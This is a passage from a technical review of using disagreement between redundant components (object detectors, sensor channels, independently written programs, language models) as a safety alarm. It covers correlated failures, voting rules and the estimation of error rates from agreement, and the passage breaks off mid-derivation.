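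Nagao and Machida also changed coverage and certainty to count objects instead of whole images. For example, an image might contain a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Neither detector gets the whole image right, so both original measures are zero. Counted by object, coverage is two thirds and certainty is one third. Reporting an object that isn't there also counts as an error, and that error is covered if at least one detector doesn't make it.

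They tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 2,000 images from each of five cameras on the front of a simulated car. In one test, they gave the central camera's images to a growing number of different detectors. They scored the combined output by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the output includes more of the real objects and fewer false detections.

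| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 90.4% | 72.5% | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 93.2% | 70.0% | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 95.0% | 66.7% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 95.6% | 62.8% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Coverage rose with each added detector, but the voted output improved much less. One detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588 on its own, and only the four-detector system under the consensus rule did better, at 0.609. The rule may partly explain that peak, because it requires agreement from two of three detectors, two of four, or three of five, and so is loosest with four. The fifth detector, SSD, was also the weakest.

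In another test, a single detector processed the views from up to five cameras, spaced 30 centimetres apart. Coverage rose from 80.6% to 90.3%, but mAP fell under every rule, from 0.522 to between 0.308 and 0.387. Nagao and Machida scored every view against the objects visible from the centre, and an object appears in a slightly different place from each camera. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be correct detections with shifted boxes. An arbitrator that compares cameras would need to correct for their positions first, or it would raise false alarms caused by differences in viewing angle.

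Nagao and Machida then added two more detectors and tried all 21 pairs and 35 triples. They conclude that combining different architectures gives higher coverage, and that combining similar ones, especially within the YOLO family, gives higher certainty. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair, at 92.9%, while the three pairs of YOLO models reached 84% to 85%. But different architectures evidently did not guarantee different errors, since SSD paired with a YOLO model did no better, at 84% to 86%, and SSD with YOLOv5n had the lowest coverage of all 21 pairs.

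The paper recommends choosing a third detector that has low certainty with both existing ones. Starting from FCOS and SSD, this favours RT-DETR, which brings coverage to 94.7%, over YOLOv11n, which brings it to 94.1%. The gain is small, and the data come from one simulated town. Across the 35 triples, higher coverage also correlated with a better voted result under the affirmative rule, with a coefficient of 0.72. The triples draw on only seven detectors, so they provide far fewer than 35 independent pieces of evidence.

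Nagao and Machida did not test an alarm, but their figures give a rough idea of how often one would go off. For FCOS and SSD, coverage exceeds certainty by 25 percentage points, so the two detectors would disagree on at least a quarter of the objects in an average image, counting phantoms. For YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, the minimum is about 9%. The pair that covers the most errors would also raise the most alarms, unless the arbitrator ignored objects that don't matter.

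### Giving better models more weight

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, had three networks classify photographs of traffic signs and gave more weight to the votes of the safer networks. The researchers graded every possible confusion between signs by its likely consequences. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign counted as harmless, while reading a limit of 30 as 80 counted as severe. In the risk score, a severe error weighed ten times as much as a minor one.

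They used half of a 12,630-image test set to measure each network's risk. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its risk, which gave AlexNet 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. The other half produced these results:

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
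| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Weighted vote | 97.13% | 16 | 27 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |
| Soft vote with weights from GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 |

Majority voting was less accurate than the best network alone. When all three networks disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of the three, which probably lowered the system's accuracy.

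In the weighted vote, EfficientNetB0 holds more than half the total weight, so the other two models can never outvote it and the system should always give EfficientNetB0's answer. The system's published error counts almost match EfficientNetB0's, but its published accuracy is a percentage point lower, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint.

Weighted soft voting had the fewest severe errors, and the weaker networks did contribute to it, because it adds up probabilities. Gao and colleagues write that it was also the most accurate method, but in their results the version with weights from GPT-4o, a language model, was slightly more accurate. All these differences are small. Compared with EfficientNetB0 alone, weighted soft voting made six fewer severe errors and classified about 17 more of the 6,315 images correctly.

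Gao and colleagues also attacked the networks with images whose pixels they had changed slightly to cause errors. The stronger of two attack methods, at its milder setting, lowered accuracy to 47% for AlexNet, 57% for VGG16 and 55% for EfficientNetB0. They report that voting made the system more robust, but a single attack method still badly reduced the accuracy of three different architectures. Every voting rule they tested always gave an answer, so none raised an alarm when all three networks gave different answers, which would be an obvious reason to do so.

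### A simpler component in reserve

Voting treats the components as alternatives of roughly the same kind. The Simplex architecture, which *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) credits to Sha, gives them unequal roles. As *Savvy* (2024) describes it, a complex, high-performance system and a simpler, high-assurance system run in parallel. The complex system stays in control unless it violates safety, in which case decision logic can hand control to the simpler one.

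This avoids a problem with comparing steering angles. The complex system can choose a very different path from the simpler one without triggering anything, as long as its path stays within the safety limits. But those limits are hard to set. Ashmore and colleagues list as an open problem how to define a monitor that protects safety and still leaves a learned model enough freedom to be worth using.

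*SafetyNet* (2021) reports a simulated test of such limits. A learned planner proposed a path, and a fallback layer replaced it if, for example, it left the drivable surface, touched another road user's predicted path or required impossibly sharp steering. Collisions fell by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but passive, overly cautious driving rose by 29.5%. The check relies on predictions about other road users, so it presumably can't help with a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

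A reserve component can also serve as a source of disagreement if it runs alongside the main component. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares several designs for automated cars. In one, a safety path runs all the time (hot standby), so its plan is always available for comparison. In another, a fallback path starts only after a failure (cold standby), so it has no plan to compare before then.

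Manufacturers like this arrangement because they don't have to develop a large learned planner to the strictest safety grade, which would be very hard. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics and software, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. In the hot-standby design, the simple safety path has to meet ASIL D, but the complex path needs only ordinary quality management.

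### Separate sensors on the road

BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road combines a vote with a fallback. It works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) is the company's own account of the system, with simplified examples and illustrative numbers. In the example design, radar, camera and lidar each feed a separate channel. Each channel requests emergency braking if it detects an object too close in the car's lane, and the car brakes if at least two channels request it. A single channel therefore can't prevent braking by missing an obstacle or cause it by reporting one that isn't there.

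An additional "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, and the vote overrides it only if that channel's response is too weak. The production system is somewhat more complicated, and switches to a safe fallback path when at least two sensor channels detect that the car is breaking a safety constraint. Because the channels vote on a yes-or-no question, the system doesn't need to match boxes between sensors. But two channels that miss the same obstacle will outvote the one that detects it.

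Separate channels also make testing much cheaper, at least on paper. If the three sensors miss a pedestrian independently with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that at least two miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

Werling and colleagues suppose that, in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the uncertainty of such small counts, they estimate the sensors' miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The formula then gives a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 90,000 encounters. BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole instead of each sensor.

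The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 makes two sensors fail together, perhaps because of heavy spray. The system would then fail about ten times as often as the formula predicts, and 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

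Mobileye, which supplied the camera system for the first Autopilot, makes a bolder claim for a similar idea. *AV safety demands true redundancy* describes a camera-only subsystem as the backbone and a radar and lidar subsystem as its backup, each with its own fleet of test cars. In *True Redundancy*, the company claims that this design needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions if the system merges all the sensor data first. The arithmetic works if the subsystems fail independently, since 10,000 times 10,000 is 100 million. Mobileye also says the car can keep driving safely if one subsystem fails, which is plausible when a camera stops working but less so when both subsystems are running and contradict each other.

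NVIDIA uses a different pairing in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end system, in which learned software turns sensor data into driving decisions, runs alongside what the company calls a "parallel classical safety stack" and describes as safety-certified. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports NVIDIA vice president Sarah Tariq's explanation that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the one from the AI system. If that second-hand account is right, a mismatch leads to a choice between two plans and not necessarily to a warning. These are developers' descriptions of their products, not tests of disagreement as an alarm.

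In a closer test, Aslam and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a camera model and a lidar model. Their monitor compares the class, distance and size of each detected object, and raises a flag if the differences exceed thresholds based on a hazard analysis. It compares only objects inside a zone around the car that changes with speed, steering angle and braking distance. This prevents alarms about distant or harmless objects, which would otherwise be frequent because a lidar usually has a longer range and a wider view than a camera.

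In a car park, the researchers put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model detected only a few scattered points and assigned no class. When the box entered the zone, the monitor flagged the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop. The mechanism worked, but the test is weak evidence for the value of comparing the models, because the box was a real obstacle and a car relying on its camera alone would also have had reason to brake. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no rates of false alarms or misses. Their design requires a majority of models to confirm each object, so with two models, both must agree. They have not yet validated the switch to the hand-written backup.

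Safety standards are of limited help with systems like these. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 26262 allows a manufacturer using three channels to develop each one to a lower ASIL grade only if each channel satisfies the original safety requirement by itself. No camera, radar or lidar channel detects every obstacle, so BMW had to develop each one to the full grade even though the channels vote. Under the standard, developers are also expected to fix every error they identify, but perception systems always have some errors left.

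ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a car's perception and decision-making when nothing has broken. Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to turn an acceptable level of risk for the whole car into targets for its components. ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to machine learning, assumes that developers have already set those targets. BMW developed its own statistical framework for deriving them.

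### Saving disagreements for training

Disagreement can be useful even if it triggers no immediate action. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, a way of choosing which examples to label. Several models learn from the same labelled data and then classify unlabelled examples. A person labels an example on which the models disagree, because the label will rule out some of them, and training continues. No one has to react in time, so a false alarm wastes only some labelling effort.

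Aslam and colleagues built a car that saves its sensor data and the models' outputs whenever a monitor raises a flag. Their only retraining test used a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs rather than comparing two components. An actor lay in the road, and the monitor flagged the unusual posture and stopped the car. After retraining on the recording, the perception model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised a flag. The test shows that retraining on flagged recordings can work for a scene the researchers had just recorded, but not that the model would recognise someone lying in a different position on a different road.

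Logging disagreements also misses the errors that two components share, since those never trigger a recording. Retraining both components on the saved scenes can make the monitor less sensitive, because the two will then have more training data in common and may become more likely to make the same mistakes.

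## How often independent components fail together

McAllister and colleagues' formula for agreed answers and BMW's estimate of missed pedestrians both multiply failure rates, which is valid only if the components fail independently. Engineers were already relying on that assumption in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two systems that worked as disagreement alarms. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a set delay if their outputs differed too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and switched the lights to red if their results differed.

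Neither alarm can respond to a mistake that both programs make. If the programs failed independently, they would very rarely make the same mistake, but keeping the teams apart does not make their programs fail independently.

### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat each team's program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for the task. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input *x*. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. On any one input the two draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability *q*(*x*)². The probability that both fail in use is the average of this over all the inputs that occur:

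P(both fail) = mean of *q*² = (mean of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. Independent failures would give (mean of *q*)² alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, separately built programs will on average fail together more often than independence would imply, even if the teams never communicate.

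Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, and a randomly chosen program has a 1% chance of failing on each, while the other 10% are hard, and the chance is 41%. A program then fails on 5% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. In this example they fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%, nearly seven times as many. When one program fails, there is an 82% chance that the input is hard, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 5% to about 34%. On a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers must match, a disagreement alarm would therefore miss about a third of the primary system's errors.

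Redundancy still helps in this example. A majority of three programs fails on an input with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which averages 3.7% over all inputs. That is better than the 5% of a single program but much worse than the 0.7% that independence would give. On inputs where most programs fail, however, a vote is more likely to fail than one program chosen at random. At *q* = 60%, for instance, the vote fails 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee therefore worked out a condition under which several versions are better than one.

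*Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) points out that these figures are averages over all possible pairs, whereas an engineer has one particular pair. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a finished program by its failure set, the inputs it handles wrongly. If two programs each fail on 5% of inputs, they could fail together on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if their failure sets don't overlap, to 5%, if the sets are identical. The average doesn't show where a given pair falls in that range.

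### Combining different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by two different methods. An input then has two difficulties, *q*ᴬ for programs built by method A and *q*ᴮ for those built by method B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of *q*ᴬ) × (mean of *q*ᴮ) + covariance of *q*ᴬ and *q*ᴮ.

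The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independence predicts. The following example keeps the earlier failure rates but gives each method its own hard inputs.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | A program fails | B program fails | Two A programs both fail | An A and a B program both fail |
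|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both methods | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Hard for method A | 10% | 41% | 1% | 16.81% | 0.41% |
| Hard for method B | 10% | 1% | 41% | 0.01% | 0.41% |
| All inputs | 100% | 5% | 5% | 1.69% | 0.09% |

All the programs are equally reliable, but replacing one A program with a B program cuts the rate of coincident failures from 1.69% to 0.09%, below the 0.25% expected if programs failed independently.

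A mixed pair can't do worse than the average of the two same-method pairs. Because (*q*ᴬ − *q*ᴮ)² is never negative, the mean of *q*ᴬ*q*ᴮ can't exceed half the sum of the means of (*q*ᴬ)² and (*q*ᴮ)². This is a reason to vary the method even if nobody knows which inputs are hard, although two programs from a much better method may still beat a mixed pair. How much a mixed pair gains depends on the two difficulties, and measuring those would take many programs built by each method.

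Later debugging can also undo some of the benefit of using two versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. For example, if both versions go through the same tests, developers will correct the failures those tests reveal in either one. The remaining faults will be in the places the tests missed, which are the same for both versions.

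### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that decided from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming object. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false values, and any difference from a heavily tested reference program counted as a failure.

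The students used a function supplied by Knight and Leveson to compare decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences wouldn't look like failures. Each program also had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a single set might have removed the same common faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed, and the other four were right more than 99% of the time. Yet on some inputs eight of the programs failed at once. If programs with such low failure rates failed independently, the chance of seeing even one such input in a million tests would be less than one in a billion. Knight and Leveson, as quoted on Ganssle's engineering blog, reject the independence model at the 99% confidence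 level for this particular problem.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the Knight and Leveson experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment did have limits. The programmers were students, most of whom had only a few months of work experience. They each spent about 48 hours on a single problem in a single language, Pascal, with no required development method. A stricter process might have removed some of the shared faults. But one counterexample is enough to show that independent work doesn't guarantee independent failures.

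Knight and Leveson advised using N-version programming with care and including dependent errors in any reliability calculation. Their experiment did not show that extra versions are useless. Fifteen years later, Littlewood and colleagues wrote that several versions can be expected to bring some gain over one, but that there was no agreement on how much.

Testing can't easily show how often components fail together in the systems where it matters most. For flight-control software, Littlewood and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours (about 114,000 years). A shared fault that appeared once in 10 million hours would be 100 times too frequent, but testers would have to run the software for over 1,100 years to expect to see it once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments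 cannot justify the independence assumption when the required reliability is this high.

### The same task for coding agents

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting again with multiple versions of the same program because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, using coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each model for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

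In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two of the other 21 failed together, compared with the 115 inputs expected if failures were independent.

Most of these coincident failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

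The published totals match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs made this mistake and failed on the same 419 inputs, and two others both failed on ten more. The 18 included programs in all three languages. If one of them were the primary system and the secondary were chosen at random from the other 47 programs, the secondary would have a 36% chance of having the same fault. The comparison would then probably raise no warning on any of the 419 inputs. If the secondary didn't have the fault, the comparison would expose it on all of them.

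Comparing the 429 coincident failures with the 115 predicted under independence understates the dependence between the programs. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so it would often have failed at the same time as another even if failures were independent. Without that program, the prediction drops to about 30, while the number of coincident failures stays at 429.

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. On average, a group failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without that program, the averages would be roughly 123 for a group and 173 for a single program. In about 31% of the groups, at least two members have the circle fault, so the vote fails on the 419 inputs. Even so, 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

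Voting can therefore help even when failures are strongly correlated. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But it comes from a single specification that has been public for decades, so some of the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

### Generated code on other problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They had 12 language models solve 224 problems from programming contests in five programming languages, and discarded any program that failed three basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If there are *T* tests and the two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of them,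 the expected overlap is

*E* = *F*₁*F*₂/*T*.

The score *Z* is the number of tests that both programs fail, minus the number expected if they failed independently (*E*), divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. A score of zero means that the programs fail together as often as independence predicts. Suppose one program fails three of ten tests and the other fails two. The expected overlap is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.61. If the first program also fails both tests that the second fails, *Z* is 2.3.

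The average *Z* was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Because the calculation treats all tests as equally hard, some of *Z* must come from differences in difficulty, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. This doesn't make *Z* misleading for an engineer, because a coincident failure does the same damage whatever caused it.

Voting among five programs raised average reliability only slightly, from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made hardly any. The most reliable pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone.

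Nogueira and colleagues are much less positive about voting than Ron and colleagues, partly because they also compare a vote with the best model, not just the average one. Voting couldn't have beaten the best programs in the repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment either, because those programs had no failures. A vote protects builders who can't tell which of their programs is best, but it adds much less if they can find out by testing.

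### Image classifiers

Learned models show the same pattern. In the arguing machines experiment on ImageNet, ResNet-50 was wrong on 25.2% of the images and VGG-16 on 29.0%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.252 × 0.290 = 7.3% of images, usually with different labels. But they gave the same wrong label on 10.7% of images, which is more than independence predicts for all joint errors, whether or not the labels match.

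On about 20% of the images, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were both wrong, whether or not they gave the same wrong label. VGG-16 failed on roughly 80% of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, compared with 29% of images overall. The networks gave the same wrong label on about 5,300 of the 50,000 images. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, they would have done so on about four.

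The assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly across the labels is unrealistic, because a network that misjudges a photograph of one kind of dog will probably name another kind of dog. Mislabeled photographs may also add to the number of shared errors. If both networks correctly name what a mislabeled photograph shows, the test counts their answers as a shared error.

### Language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, which has 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with a third for random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42.3%, compared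 with 12.7% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But more accurate models also tended to agree more, even across companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicts that two models from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One possible reason is that better models make fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of their errors are on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

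This would make upgrading both components a less effective way to make a monitor safer. The upgraded components would make fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors they made together would go undetected.

Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their programming study failed less like the others. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result because the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests, taking into account how many each one failed, and ignored what the wrong outputs were. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same answer on questions they both got wrong. Two strong models could fail together less often and still be more likely to give the same wrong answer when they do. The tasks and models also differed, so either trend may not hold everywhere.

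Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than it would be if the models erred independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, whose accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, above the average but below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 15 models with 74.6% accuracy erred independently, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time.

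The paper reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this figure is the share of those models that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model missed would count as 100% and inflate the average. The voting result is clearer evidence that the models' errors are correlated.

Coverage, the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly, was much higher, at 98.4%. An alarm for any disagreement among the 15 models would have missed at most five of the questions that at least one model got wrong, but it would also have gone off on at least two thirds of all the questions.

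### Predicting which models fail alike

Knowing which models are likely to share errors would help in designing a monitor, but who made them is only a limited guide. After controlling for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

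Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, and measured how much a compression program could save by compressing two models' answers together. With *C* for compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

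[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 130 bytes together, they share many patterns and the distance is 0.25. If they compress to 210 bytes together, the distance is 0.92. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of each answer and measured the distance again. They subtracted the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled texts, which left a measure of differences in how the models arrange their text.

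They compared this with the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks. To measure correlated failure, they took all the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong and found the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. A disagreement alarm would miss exactly that share. It ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% among four example pairs on a set of hard science questions, so the choice of pair matters a great deal. The same calculation for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on ImageNet gives about 31%.

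Nearly every model gives some of the same wrong answers, so Tieman and Markou adjusted for how much the other models agreed on wrong answers to each question. After this adjustment, pairs of models that arranged their text more differently tended to share fewer errors. The rank correlation between difference in arrangement and shared error averaged −0.216, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in what their answers meant, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The adjusted measure of shared error was about half as large for the most different pairs (0.086) as for the most similar ones (0.167). Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared error.

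A correlation of −0.216 is weak and accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. It might help an engineer narrow a list of candidates, but it can't replace testing the chosen pair on the actual task. Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining models that score as different makes a group more reliable.

### Where shared errors come from

An ambiguous specification can mislead developers who work independently. In the launch-interceptor task, two conditions about angles can be programmed in two mathematically equivalent ways. Under the tolerance the specification requires for comparing numbers, these give different answers in very close cases. Ron and colleagues' reference program used one way and some of the agents' programs used the other, so those programs counted as wrong. Comparing components can't expose an unintended reading that they all share. If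 the components are based on different readings, the alarm may reveal a fault in the specification even though each program is a reasonable interpretation of it.

Common shortcuts can cause shared errors even when the specification is clear. The circle mistake is one example, and Nogueira and colleagues found others when they inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, a program had to decide from the layout of a grid whether certain values were connected. Thirty-four faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. A shared mistake like this may still trigger an alarm, because the programs don't all fail on the same inputs. It also means that programs with different failure patterns may share the same flawed approach.

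Other inputs are hard for all the components. Knight and Leveson's students named surprisingly similar parts of the task when asked what had given them the most trouble. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark referred to a document that the models had not received, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. Adding a sixteenth model with the same limits wouldn't help with such questions, but giving one model the missing document might.

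The right answer to several hard questions was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a more specific option. One question was faulty, with an answer that read "thirty percent (10%)". When every model appears to make the same mistake, the answer key is worth checking too.

Shared training data can spread the same gaps and false statements to many models, and a buyer may be unable to see the overlap. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An engineer who paired these models because they had different makers would have had almost no warning from disagreement when both were wrong.

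Attackers can also cause shared errors on purpose. An image altered to fool one network often fools networks trained by other people, probably because networks trained on similar data learn to rely on many of the same visual features. An attacker can therefore prepare the image on their own model, without access to either component of the monitor.

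## What a disagreement rate says about the error rate

Labels are expensive, and for many systems in use they arrive late or never. A disagreement rate can be computed from the two components' outputs alone. If it also revealed how often the components are wrong, an engineer could track a system's accuracy without anyone checking its answers. Several methods try to estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate. Each has to assume something about the cases where both components give the same wrong answer, because the disagreement rate doesn't count them.

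### Two components

Take a task with two possible answers. Let *a* and *b* be the error rates of the two components, and let *c* be the rate at which both fail on the same input. The first component fails alone on a share *a* − *c* of the inputs and the second on *b* − *c*. These are the only inputs on which they disagree, so the disagreement rate is

*d* = *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

Suppose each component is wrong 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of inputs and they disagree on 18%, nearly twice the error rate of either. If both fail on the same 8% of inputs, they disagree on only 4%. With these error rates, the disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

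When two components disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 18% of inputs, at least one has an error rate of 9% or more. But the disagreement rate doesn't set a maximum error rate, which is what someone relying on the system would want to know.

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) derives a maximum error rate by adding an assumption. Co-training trains two classifiers on mostly unlabelled data, each using a different part of the input. For example, to decide whether a name refers to a person, an organisation or a place, one classifier might use only the name and the other only the surrounding words. The added assumption is that among names of the same true class, the name and the surrounding words are independent. Any link between the two classifiers' answers must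 then come from the true class, so close agreement is evidence that both are tracking it.

Their bound allows for sample size and for classifiers that sometimes give no answer. Without those complications it is fairly simple. Among the inputs that the second classifier puts in a given class, let *δ* be the share on which the first disagrees. If *δ* is below one half for every class, the first classifier's error rate on that class is at most

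*δ*/(1 − 2*δ*).

With two equally common classes and independent 10% error rates, *δ* is 18% and the formula gives a maximum error rate of 28%, which is correct but loose. If each classifier still has a 10% error rate but they fail together on 8% of inputs, *δ* is 4% and the formula gives a maximum of 4.3%, less than half the true rate. The bound fails in the second case because its assumption is false, and Dasgupta and colleagues say the assumption holds at best approximately in practice.

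Unlabelled data also can't show which class is which. Two classifiers that always swap "safe" and "unsafe" agree perfectly and are wrong every time. Dasgupta and colleagues use a small amount of labelled data to match the labels to the classes.

### Three components

If failures are independent, a third component makes it possible to calculate each error rate exactly. On a two-answer task, independence means that *c* = *ab*. The agreement rate *A*, which is 1 − *d*, is then 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab*, and this rearranges to

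2*A* − 1 = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*).

A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns. Three components form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. Write *A*₁₂ for the agreement rate between components 1 and 2, and so on. Multiplying the two equations that involve component 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other two error rates:

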